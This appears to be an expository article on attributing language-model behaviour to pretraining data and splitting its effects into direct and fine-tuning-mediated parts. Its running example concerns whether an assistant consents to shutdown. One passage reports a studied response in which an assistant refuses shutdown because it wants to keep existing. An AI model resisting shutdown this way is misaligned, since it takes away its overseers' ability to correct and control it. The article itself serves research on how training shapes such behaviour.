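# Direct and Mediated Effects of Pretraining Data on Fine-Tuned Language Models

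## Training stages and what data attribution measures

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its training data were different. This is harder for large language models because they are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. They then fine-tune it into an assistant on much smaller sets of conversations, preferences and graded tasks. A pretraining text can affect the assistant because what the model learned from it survives fine-tuning, or because it changes what the model learns during fine-tuning.

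Suppose a user tells an assistant that the experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down, and the assistant consents without bargaining. If the pretraining corpus held many stories about obedient machines, those stories could have led to this same answer in two ways. The base model may already have tended to continue such conversations with consent, and fine-tuning left that tendency alone. Or the base model may have had no such tendency, and the stories only made the later safety training work.

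In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a response in which an assistant refuses to consent to shutdown because it would like to go on existing and learning. They searched pretraining text for the sequences that most raised the probability of this refusal. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights), the top result was a science-fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results shared little with the refusal except short strings of words. The scores came from pretrained models, but the refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned one. Grosse and colleagues therefore read their results as evidence about the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, not about why the final assistant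 gave one response rather than another. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, left fine-tuning to further research.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is a useful example because the institute released the data and checkpoints for every stage. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage trained the model on long documents. All later training counts as fine-tuning.

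Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts. Preference optimisation then uses comparisons between responses. The older method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Olmo 3 uses DPO and finishes with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can normally check the answer.

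Each training stage passes mainly a file of weights to the next. Pretraining may also pass midtraining its optimiser state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps about its recent steps. The documents are not passed on, so a story about an obedient machine can affect the assistant only through the weights and optimiser state it helped to set.

Fine-tuning starts from those numbers, though, and also uses them to generate some of its data, since people rank responses the model has written and reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." An earlier model can also limit how far the model changes during this stage, through the usual penalty, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that keeps the model close to a reference model. So the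 same fine-tuning recipe can teach different things to different base models. Developers already plan for this. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare for later stages, and they judged candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting base model responded to post-training.

### Remove, retrain, compare

Attribution rests on a counterfactual. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training point had been absent. Write $\theta$ for the weights after training on everything, $\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after the same training without document $z$, and $f$ for a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the assistant consents to shutdown. The leave-one-out effect is

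$$\Delta_f(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta).$$

A negative value means the document supported the behaviour. Training also depends on random initial weights and data order, so a fair comparison either averages over many reruns or holds both fixed.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed-chance approach to a real training stage. They re-ran the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier AI2 model, and replaced small parts of the data with new documents. The documents came in 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair was inserted. They compared the result with AI2's original run, which had the same data order everywhere else. For documents the model had never seen, one exposure raised log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token relative to the held-out partner,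 making each token about 2 per cent more probable. ArXiv papers that were not inserted gained 0.042 nats per token through spillover from related text, more than the 0.023 that an inserted arXiv paper gained over its partner. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed much of that spillover to the inserted documents.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through identical post-training, and 89 per cent of the average effect remained. They measured how well each model predicts the document's own text, which is narrower than how it behaves in a conversation. Post-training ran separately on each model, so the figure is a total effect that includes anything the documents changed about post-training.

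Nobody can afford to repeat this for every document at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and cost roughly $2.75 million. Their collection of scientific PDFs alone has 22.3 million documents longer than 8,000 tokens. Repeating the full training run once for each of those documents would cost about $61 trillion.

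### The influence function

An influence function replaces the rerun with a calculation at the trained weights. Training lowers a loss, which for a language model is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian is a table of how those rates change as the weights move. It describes the curvature of the loss, which climbs steeply on either side of the minimum in some directions and is nearly flat in others. The inverse Hessian converts a push on the weights into the distance they move, which is short in steep directions and long in flat ones.

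The derivation is brief. Let $J$ be the average loss over $N$ documents, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on document $z$, and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise $J$. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the gradients must cancel, so $\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$. For a small shift $\Delta\theta$ the gradient of $J$ is approximately $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and hence $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The chain rule then gives the effect on the behaviour per unit of extra weight:

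$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Adding one more copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. Some papers drop the minus sign because they score the effect of removing an example instead of adding one.

The rightmost factor, $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, gives the direction and strength of the document's push on the weights. It tends to be large for text that the model predicts badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data, since the weights move furthest in directions that raise the loss on the rest of the corpus only slightly. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ measures how much the behaviour changes as the weights move in each direction. A document can push hard on the weights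 and still have no influence on shutdown answers, if it moves the weights in directions that don't affect those answers.

A model with a single weight illustrates both the method and its error. The data are 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from the weight. The best weight is the mean, 6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing 12 will change the weight by $(6-12)/4 = -1.5$. The true change is $-2$, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 4. The estimate is $(N-1)/N$ of the true change, where $N$ is the number of data points, so the error hardly matters when there are millions of them.

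The problems are worse for language models, because the formula assumes a unique minimum and developers stop training before the weights reach any minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that has a small constant added to its diagonal. The modified formula estimates a somewhat different quantity, which is how the weights would respond to the document if they had to stay close to their trained values. Grosse and colleagues expected the method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

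Model size is the other obstacle, because the exact Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Practical methods therefore use compressed approximations. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several such methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs, though each benchmark run scored only 512 training sequences.

The formula also covers only one training stage. It uses the base model's weights and the curvature of the pretraining loss, and the behaviour has to be measurable in the base model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to include fine-tuning.

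### Checking estimates against retraining

On small models, influence estimates can be checked by removing a training example and retraining. Koh and Liang did this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

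For larger models, the usual test removes groups of training examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines the linear datamodelling score, which is computed by drawing random subsets of the training data and training a model on each. The attribution scores within each subset are added up to predict the model's behaviour, and the score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order. Results also vary with the random seed, so *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) averages several retrainings with different seeds for each subset. Reinforcement learning needs even more averaging. *RL-IF* (2026) reports that in simulated control tasks the effect of a single sample is very hard to distinguish from noise. Its test removes 4,096 samples at a time and repeats each retraining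 32 times.

A good rank correlation does not show that the top-scoring texts have the property a query depends on. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using GPT-2-type models with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences with some property from a corpus, trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the queries that only the full model got right. They then checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query came from the removed set. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent did. For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), at most 30 per cent did, although keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best figure was 35 per cent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of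 its two names, such as Paris without France.

Most of the other high-scoring sentences for the grammatical queries were still indirectly relevant, so the scores are informative. But a high score for a robot story is only tentative evidence that the story influenced the model, and a removal experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Treatment, mediator and outcome

A perfect leave-one-out estimate, with every training stage rerun, would still give only the total effect of the stories on the assistant. Dividing that total into direct and mediated effects requires some terms from causal inference. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if changing X would change Y while all other variables are held fixed.

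Suppose that parents replace a child's old piano with a better one. The purchase is the treatment, the variable that someone sets, and the outcome is how the child's playing sounds a year later. The new piano affects the outcome directly because it sounds better even when played the same way. It is also more pleasant to play, so the child practises more and plays better. Hours of practice are a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. To isolate the direct effect, one would have to compare the two pianos with practice fixed at the hours the child would have put in on the old one.

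In the shutdown case, the treatment is the presence of the stories in the corpus, and the outcome is the probability that the assistant consents. The mediator is what fine-tuning does to the model. Researchers can represent this by the fine-tuning update, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. The stories may affect the outcome through what the base weights retain, with the update unchanged, and they may also affect it by changing the update.

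Knowing whether the effect is direct or mediated helps a developer decide what to edit. If it is direct, the model learned the behaviour from the stories themselves, so the corpus is the natural place to intervene. If it is mediated, the stories made safety training more effective, and better safety data might achieve the same thing. Testing that would take much less time, since the base stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. A mediated effect is also easier to lose by accident, because tests on the base model may not detect it and a new fine-tuning dataset could remove it even if the corpus stayed the same.

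Data attribution can be used to explain a model's behaviour, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that its "distinctive utility is explanation". They reason that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it, whereas a property that explains why those documents mattered can be tested on another corpus and turned into a filter that takes little compute.

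Their main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic output in a small language model. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but damaged the model's general ability to predict text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. After Coalson and colleagues separated these and suppressed the relevant tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The improvement came from knowing which content in the documents mattered, but the study tested only one corpus, so it doesn't show whether the property would carry over to another.

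Matlin and colleagues separate five questions: which data contributed, what might explain the contribution, whether the explanation predicts new outcomes, whether a change to the data helps, and how the data shapes the model's computation. Answering one does not settle the others. Similarly, proof that deleting the stories weakens the assistant's consent would not establish the route of their influence, because the base model could have retained the behaviour or safety training could have instilled it. The researchers' case for explanation is still a proposal, without new experiments. They say it fails if filters derived from attribution do no better on fresh corpora than simpler filters given the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution.

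## Which part of fine-tuning is the mediator

The stories about obedient machines can affect the shutdown answer only by changing the base weights, and the base weights can affect it only through the final weights. Write $D$ for the presence of the stories, $\theta_0$ for the base weights, $\theta_1$ for the weights after fine-tuning and $Y$ for the probability of consent. The plainest causal graph is then a single chain:

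$$D \to \theta_0 \to \theta_1 \to Y.$$

Nothing in this graph is direct. With $\theta_1$ held fixed, adding or removing the stories changes nothing at all.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a direct effect as "an influence that is not mediated by other variables in the model". Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which variables the researcher includes in the causal model. For example, a better piano changes the sound only through its vibrating strings, but that effect still counts as direct when practice is the mediator being studied. Similarly, a researcher has to name some part of fine-tuning as the mediator and count any effect that bypasses it as direct. The main candidates are the change in the weights, the training data that the model helps to produce, and an internal trait such as a persona.

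### The fine-tuning update

Let $u = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ be the fine-tuning update. The assistant's weights are then $\theta_0 + u$, and the chain becomes two routes:

$$D \to \theta_0 \to Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to \theta_0 \to u \to Y.$$

The route through $u$ exists because fine-tuning computes each gradient at the model's current weights, so the same examples can change two base models by different amounts and in different directions. Suppose a model has one weight, and fine-tuning moves it halfway to 6. A base weight of 2 gets an update of 2 and ends at 4. If some documents raise the base weight to 3, the update shrinks to 1.5 and the weight ends at 4.5, so the total effect of the documents is $+0.5$. With the old update of 2, the weight would have ended at 5, so the direct effect is $+1$ and the effect through $u$ is $-0.5$.

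Real networks show the same dependence on the starting point. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities. The models differed only in random seed, and their final pretraining losses fell within a 5 per cent band. After fine-tuning on the same new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Models whose weights had changed less tended to generalise better (a correlation of $-0.40$). Since the differences between the base models came from the seed, the experiment doesn't show that any particular text can produce them.

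In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air on invented documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships. The dispatchers followed a charter in one copy's documents and maximised profit in the other's. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning, which ended with 8,192 examples where following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice of crew. In tests where the two conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

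The documents may have changed what the examples taught, or midtraining may have already given each copy its preference, with fine-tuning only teaching both how to do the task. Telling these apart requires asking what the assistant would do if fine-tuning had changed the weights exactly as it would have without the documents.

Anyone with the right sets of weights can try this by adding the update from one base model to another. Baines and colleagues did this for one stage of training in a separate experiment. They added the weight change from midtraining to a public model that was already instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions). The result is the same as adding the public model's instruction-tuning update to the midtrained base, so the documents could not have influenced that update, though they could still influence later training.

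### Data the model generates or ranks

Let $R$ stand for all the training data that the model generates or ranks, including its attempts during reinforcement learning, which researchers call rollouts. The routes are now

$$D \to \theta_0 \to R \to \theta_1 \to Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to \theta_0 \to \theta_1 \to Y.$$

Here, "direct" also covers effects that pass through the update but bypass $R$. An effect is direct, for example, if the documents change what the model learns from a fixed set of answers.

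In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained 150-million-parameter models on mathematical text that included two sets of worked solutions, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, each with a recognisable code style. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One model, pretrained with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in that style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM within one pass over the problems. A second model, pretrained with eight passes, started with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate.

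The initial mix of styles would not have predicted this difference. $R$ therefore has to include the whole sequence of rollouts, because each update changes later attempts. Reinforcement learning also does not always settle on one style. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that learned to use different strategies from pretraining for different types of problem.

Developers can intervene on this mediator quite easily when they generate the data in advance. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the base model writes 64 answers to each problem and then trains on the distinct correct ones. Those answers form an ordinary dataset, so a developer could train a different base model on them. This swap is harder with continuous reinforcement learning, because a model that trains on another model's attempts is no longer learning from its own.

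Pretraining can also influence how answers are ranked during fine-tuning. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama version favoured words about achievement and freedom more than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships less. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Llama and Gemma differ in much more than a few documents, so this is only indirect evidence about the shutdown stories. But if a reward model starts from the same base as the assistant, the stories could change its scores. Using a reward model built on an unrelated base would prevent this, though the stories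 could still change which answers it scores.

### A persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose a mediator inside the model. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. With $P$ for the assistant's persona, the routes are

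$$D \to \theta_0 \to \theta_1 \to P \to Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to \theta_0 \to \theta_1 \to Y.$$

The persona split separates a general change of character from a specific lesson about shutdown. If the stories made the assistant a more obedient character, its answers should also change when users correct it or deny it permission. If the stories taught only how machines respond to being switched off, those answers might stay the same. Both routes run through $\theta_1$, so the split does not separate pretraining from fine-tuning.

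Nobody observes a persona directly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) place a comparable variable, "latent bias", between pretraining and behaviour in their causal graph of irrational decision-making in language models, but they measure only the behaviour.

Interpretability researchers can partially intervene on a model's personas. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, directions in internal activity associated with personas such as "evil" appear early in pretraining and then remain stable. Adding such a direction to the model's activity steers its behaviour, but this doesn't establish that the direction contains all of the persona, or only the persona. The announcement of Anthropic's *persona selection model* also leaves open whether later training gives models goals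 of their own, beyond those of any character they simulate.

### Fixed fine-tuning data can only moderate

A fixed set of human-written conversations cannot be a mediator. The stories did not cause anyone to write them, so the causal graph has no arrow from $D$ to the dataset. The dataset has its own arrow into the update:

$$D \to \theta_0 \to u \leftarrow F,$$

where $F$ is the fine-tuning data. $F$ can make the effect of the stories larger or smaller, which is moderation. Researchers can find it hard to tell moderators from mediators, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, points out.

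Baines and colleagues found strong moderation. When they replaced 164 of their 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit, the copy midtrained on the charter followed it in only 13 per cent of test cases, down from 90. That copy could still recite the charter, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules. The experimenters supplied the new examples independently of the midtraining documents, so the drop can't show how the documents had worked before the replacement. Most conditions in the study had only one training run.

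Itzhak and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases. The fine-tuned models had more similar biases when they shared a base model than when they shared a dataset. Because the researchers chose the dataset, it was a second treatment, crossed with the choice of base model. The comparison shows that the base model affected the pattern of biases more than the dataset did, but the base model's influence could have passed through the fine-tuning update in every case.

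Fine-tuning data can become a mediator if people write it in response to the model. Suppose engineers notice that a base model argues about shutdown and write a hundred extra examples to correct it. If the obedience stories would have prevented the arguing, the engineers would not have written the extra examples, so the graph needs an arrow from $\theta_0$ to $F$.

### Surviving fine-tuning is a different question

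Researchers often measure how much of a pretraining effect remains after fine-tuning. In the one-weight example, the documents raised the base weight by 1 and the final weight by 0.5, so half the effect remained. The loss came entirely from a change in the update. But in a larger network, an unchanged update could also halve an effect, for example by weakening the connections that use what the documents taught, and there would then be no mediated effect. The 89 per cent that Banaei and colleagues measured after post-training is compatible with either explanation.

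An effect can also appear after fine-tuning when the base model showed little sign of it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to simplify problems step by step. The researchers varied how strongly pretraining grouped these steps together. Reinforcement learning reliably produced strategies that combined several steps only when the grouping was stronger. A control with a similar overall number of steps but without the grouping did not match this result. The base models had only fragments of the later strategies, so reinforcement learning could not have simply preserved a finished one. Pretraining clearly affected the result of reinforcement learning, but whether to call that effect mediated depends on how one measures the update.

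### Weights or log-probabilities

Subtracting weights is only one way to describe what fine-tuning did. If it takes a weight from 2 to 4, it has added 2, but it has also doubled the weight. Applied to a base weight of 3, these two descriptions give 5 and 6. A more serious alternative ignores the weights and compares outputs. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, write the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

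$$\log \pi_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) + \delta(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ are the models before and after fine-tuning. They call $\delta$ the "behavior delta". Their method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the delta from one model to the log-probabilities of another base and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For a choice between consent and refusal, subtracting one log-probability from the other gives the log-odds of consent, $\Lambda$, and the rescaling cancels out. The effect of the stories then splits exactly:

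$$\Delta\Lambda_{\text{ft}} = \Delta\Lambda_{\text{base}} + \Delta\Lambda_{\delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ means the value with the stories minus the value without them, and $\Lambda_\delta$ is the delta for consent minus the delta for refusal. The direct effect is the change the stories cause in the base model's log-odds, and the rest of the effect is mediated.

This can reverse the conclusion drawn from the weights. Suppose the log-odds of consent equal $r \times w$, where $r$ measures how strongly a shutdown prompt activates an internal feature for obedient machines, and $w$ measures how much that feature favours consent. The stories raise $r$ from 0 to 2, but $w$ is 0 in both base models, so both consent with a probability of 50 per cent. Fine-tuning then raises $w$ to 1 in both, using examples that don't depend on $r$. The final log-odds are 0 without the stories and 2 with them, so the probability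 of consent is 50 per cent without the stories and 88 per cent with them.

The whole effect is direct when measured by the weight update, because the update is identical in the two models, but the whole effect is mediated when measured by outputs, because the base log-odds are also identical.

Yang and Park's experiments suggest that hidden differences like these matter in practice. They trained two poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on the pretraining text. The outputs became more alike, but the poor models still generalised badly after fine-tuning, with about 7 per cent accuracy. When they instead copied the good model's internal representation, and kept pulling the poor models towards it during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 27 and 28 per cent. A split based on outputs would count any effect of these hidden differences as mediated. The output measure also has a practical weakness.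 Christian and colleagues found that differences in log-probability can be very large for words that neither model would ever produce, and they had to give those words less weight.

One reply to the objection is that each split predicts the effect of a different intervention. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches needs to know the drug's effect when patients take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. For language models, the weight split predicts what happens if a developer adds an existing update to a new base model. The output split predicts what happens if the developer leaves the new base model unchanged and corrects its probabilities as it generates text. In the example above, the splits correctly predict log-odds of 2 for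 the first procedure and 0 for the second.

This is a good reply when someone is considering one of those procedures. A developer who plans to edit the corpus and rerun all later training needs only the total effect. The reply is less satisfactory when someone wants an explanation. *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* distinguishes studies that look for ways to change an outcome from studies that try to understand a process, and someone who asks whether the stories worked through safety training usually wants to understand the process. In the example, saying that the stories built a feature and fine-tuning connected it to consent explains more than calling the effect "direct" or "mediated". If the two measures disagree, a researcher should report both.

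The weight update is still the better default for tracing documents. It includes changes that the model's outputs do not yet show, and influence functions already describe how documents move the weights. Its main limitation is that the two base models must use their weights in compatible ways. Models that start from different random seeds can store similar features in different places, so an update from one may be meaningless in the other. Keeping the initial weights and data order the same, as in a controlled leave-one-out comparison, reduces this problem. The output version needs only a shared vocabulary, so it can compare models of different sizes.

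## Controlled, natural and path-specific effects of a document

To measure the direct effect of the obedience stories, a researcher changes the base weights and holds the fine-tuning update fixed. Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect if the researcher chooses the update, and a natural direct effect if the update is the one that fine-tuning would have produced without the stories. The two effects can differ for the same model.

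### Pearl's definitions

Pearl writes $X$ for the treatment, $Z$ for the mediator and $Y$ for the outcome. The value $x^*$ is the reference, such as no drug, and $x$ is the alternative, such as taking the drug. $Z_x$ is the value the mediator takes under treatment $x$, and $Y_{xz}$ is the outcome when an experimenter sets the treatment to $x$ and the mediator to $z$. For one patient, the controlled direct effect (CDE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

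$$\text{CDE}_z = Y_{xz} - Y_{x^*z}$$

$$\text{NDE} = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

The total effect is $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$. Averaging each quantity over patients gives the effect in a population.

In Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin, the controlled direct effect compares getting the drug with not getting it when everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. For the natural direct effect, each patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no fixed dose of aspirin would stop the drug from acting directly.

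Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and responds to the drug only when also taking aspirin. This patient recovers with the drug and not without it, so the total effect is 1. But the natural direct effect is 0, since the drug fails without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is also 0, since aspirin alone does nothing. The controlled direct effect is 1 if the experimenter prescribes aspirin and 0 if the experimenter withholds it.

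So the natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl proves a different relation:

$$\text{TE}(x,x^*) = \text{NDE}(x,x^*) - \text{NIE}(x^*,x).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change. It measures what happens when a treated patient stops taking only the aspirin that the drug led them to take. For this patient it is $-1$, so the total effect is $0-(-1)=1$. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

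### The same effects for documents

*Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a procedure in which researchers modify a property of the pretraining data, continue training and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Splitting the resulting effect into direct and mediated parts requires varying the base weights and the fine-tuning update separately.

Let $Y(b,u)$ be the behaviour of a model with base weights $b$ and fine-tuning update $u$. The index $b$ is 1 if pretraining included the documents and 0 if it did not. The index $u$ is 1 if the update came from fine-tuning the base pretrained with the documents, and 0 if it came from fine-tuning the other base. Ordinary training gives $Y(1,1)$ and $Y(0,0)$. Grafted models, made by adding the update from one base to the weights of the other, give $Y(1,0)$ and $Y(0,1)$.

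The effects are

$$\text{direct} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{mediated} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

The three lines sum to the total effect, $Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)$, because $Y(1,0)$ and $Y(0,1)$ cancel and a single $-Y(0,0)$ remains. The direct and mediated effects are Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects, and the interaction is the total effect minus those two.

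Suppose the four models have these tendencies to consent to shutdown:

| Base weights | Update | Log-odds of consent | Probability of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| without stories | without stories | −4 | 1.8% |
| with stories | without stories | −2 | 11.9% |
| without stories | with stories | −2 | 11.9% |
| with stories | with stories | 0 | 50.0% |

In log-odds, the direct effect is 2, the mediated effect is 2 and the interaction is 0. In probability, the direct and mediated effects are about 10 percentage points each, and the interaction is 28 of the total 48 points. The models are the same in both cases, but the results differ because adding 2 to the log-odds changes a probability much more near 50 per cent than near zero.

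Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to say which scale they used. Log-odds seem better for explaining how a rare behaviour arose, since an interaction in probability may reflect only the shape of the curve that converts log-odds to probability. Probability is the right scale for estimating how often users will encounter the behaviour, and the interaction matters for that estimate.

Many analyses want only two parts, so they count the interaction as either direct or mediated. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, give the names for both versions:

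| Where the interaction goes | Direct part | Mediated part |
|---|---|---|
| to the mediated part | pure direct: $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$ | total indirect: $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$ |
| to the direct part | total direct: $Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)$ | pure indirect: $Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$ |

Each row adds up to the total effect. In the shutdown example, measured in probability, the mediated share is 79 per cent by the upper row and 21 per cent by the lower one. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the choice between the rows somewhat arbitrary in many settings. Pearl also uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, while Steen and Vansteelandt use it for the total indirect effect. It is therefore safer to report all three parts than to choose one row.

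### Three mechanisms that ordinary training cannot separate

Suppose an assistant shows some behaviour only if its corpus contained certain documents and it has also been through fine-tuning. Let $v$ be 1 if the model has received an update containing the change that the behaviour needs, and 0 otherwise. A model with no fine-tuning has $v=0$. At least three mechanisms fit:

- **A.** Fine-tuning always produces $v=1$, whatever the base, and $Y = b \times v$. The stories might teach the model what an obedient machine is, while fine-tuning teaches every model to act on the concepts it has.
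- **B.** Fine-tuning produces $v=1$ only from a base that has seen the documents, and $Y = v$. The stories might help safety training to instil consent, which then no longer depends on anything the stories left in the base weights.
- **C.** Fine-tuning produces $v=1$ only from a base that has seen the documents, and $Y = b \times v$. The model might need the concept of an obedient machine both to learn from safety training and to use what it learned.

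A researcher who can include or omit the documents, and can include or omit fine-tuning, has four training runs to compare. The three mechanisms predict the same results for all of them:

| Documents | Fine-tuning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| yes | no | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| no | yes | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

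The grafts separate them. In a graft, $v$ depends on which base the update came from, while $b$ depends on the base that receives it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $Y(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediated effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effect is entirely direct in A, entirely mediated in B and entirely due to interaction in C. Crossing documents with fine-tuning therefore cannot separate these components, even with more runs or a more precise measure of behaviour. The crossed design also has an interaction, because the documents affect behaviour only after fine-tuning. That interaction equals 1 under all three mechanisms, so it is a different quantity from the interaction in the three-part sum.

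If the two updates are identical, as in A, none of the document's effect passes through the update. If they differ, B and C both remain possible, and telling them apart requires testing what the update does on the other base.

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives biological examples of the difference between B and C. In the example of B, high exposure to radiation damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends. The example of C is clownfish, which are all born male. One adult male in a group becomes female, and she then needs another male to produce offspring, so males are needed at both steps.

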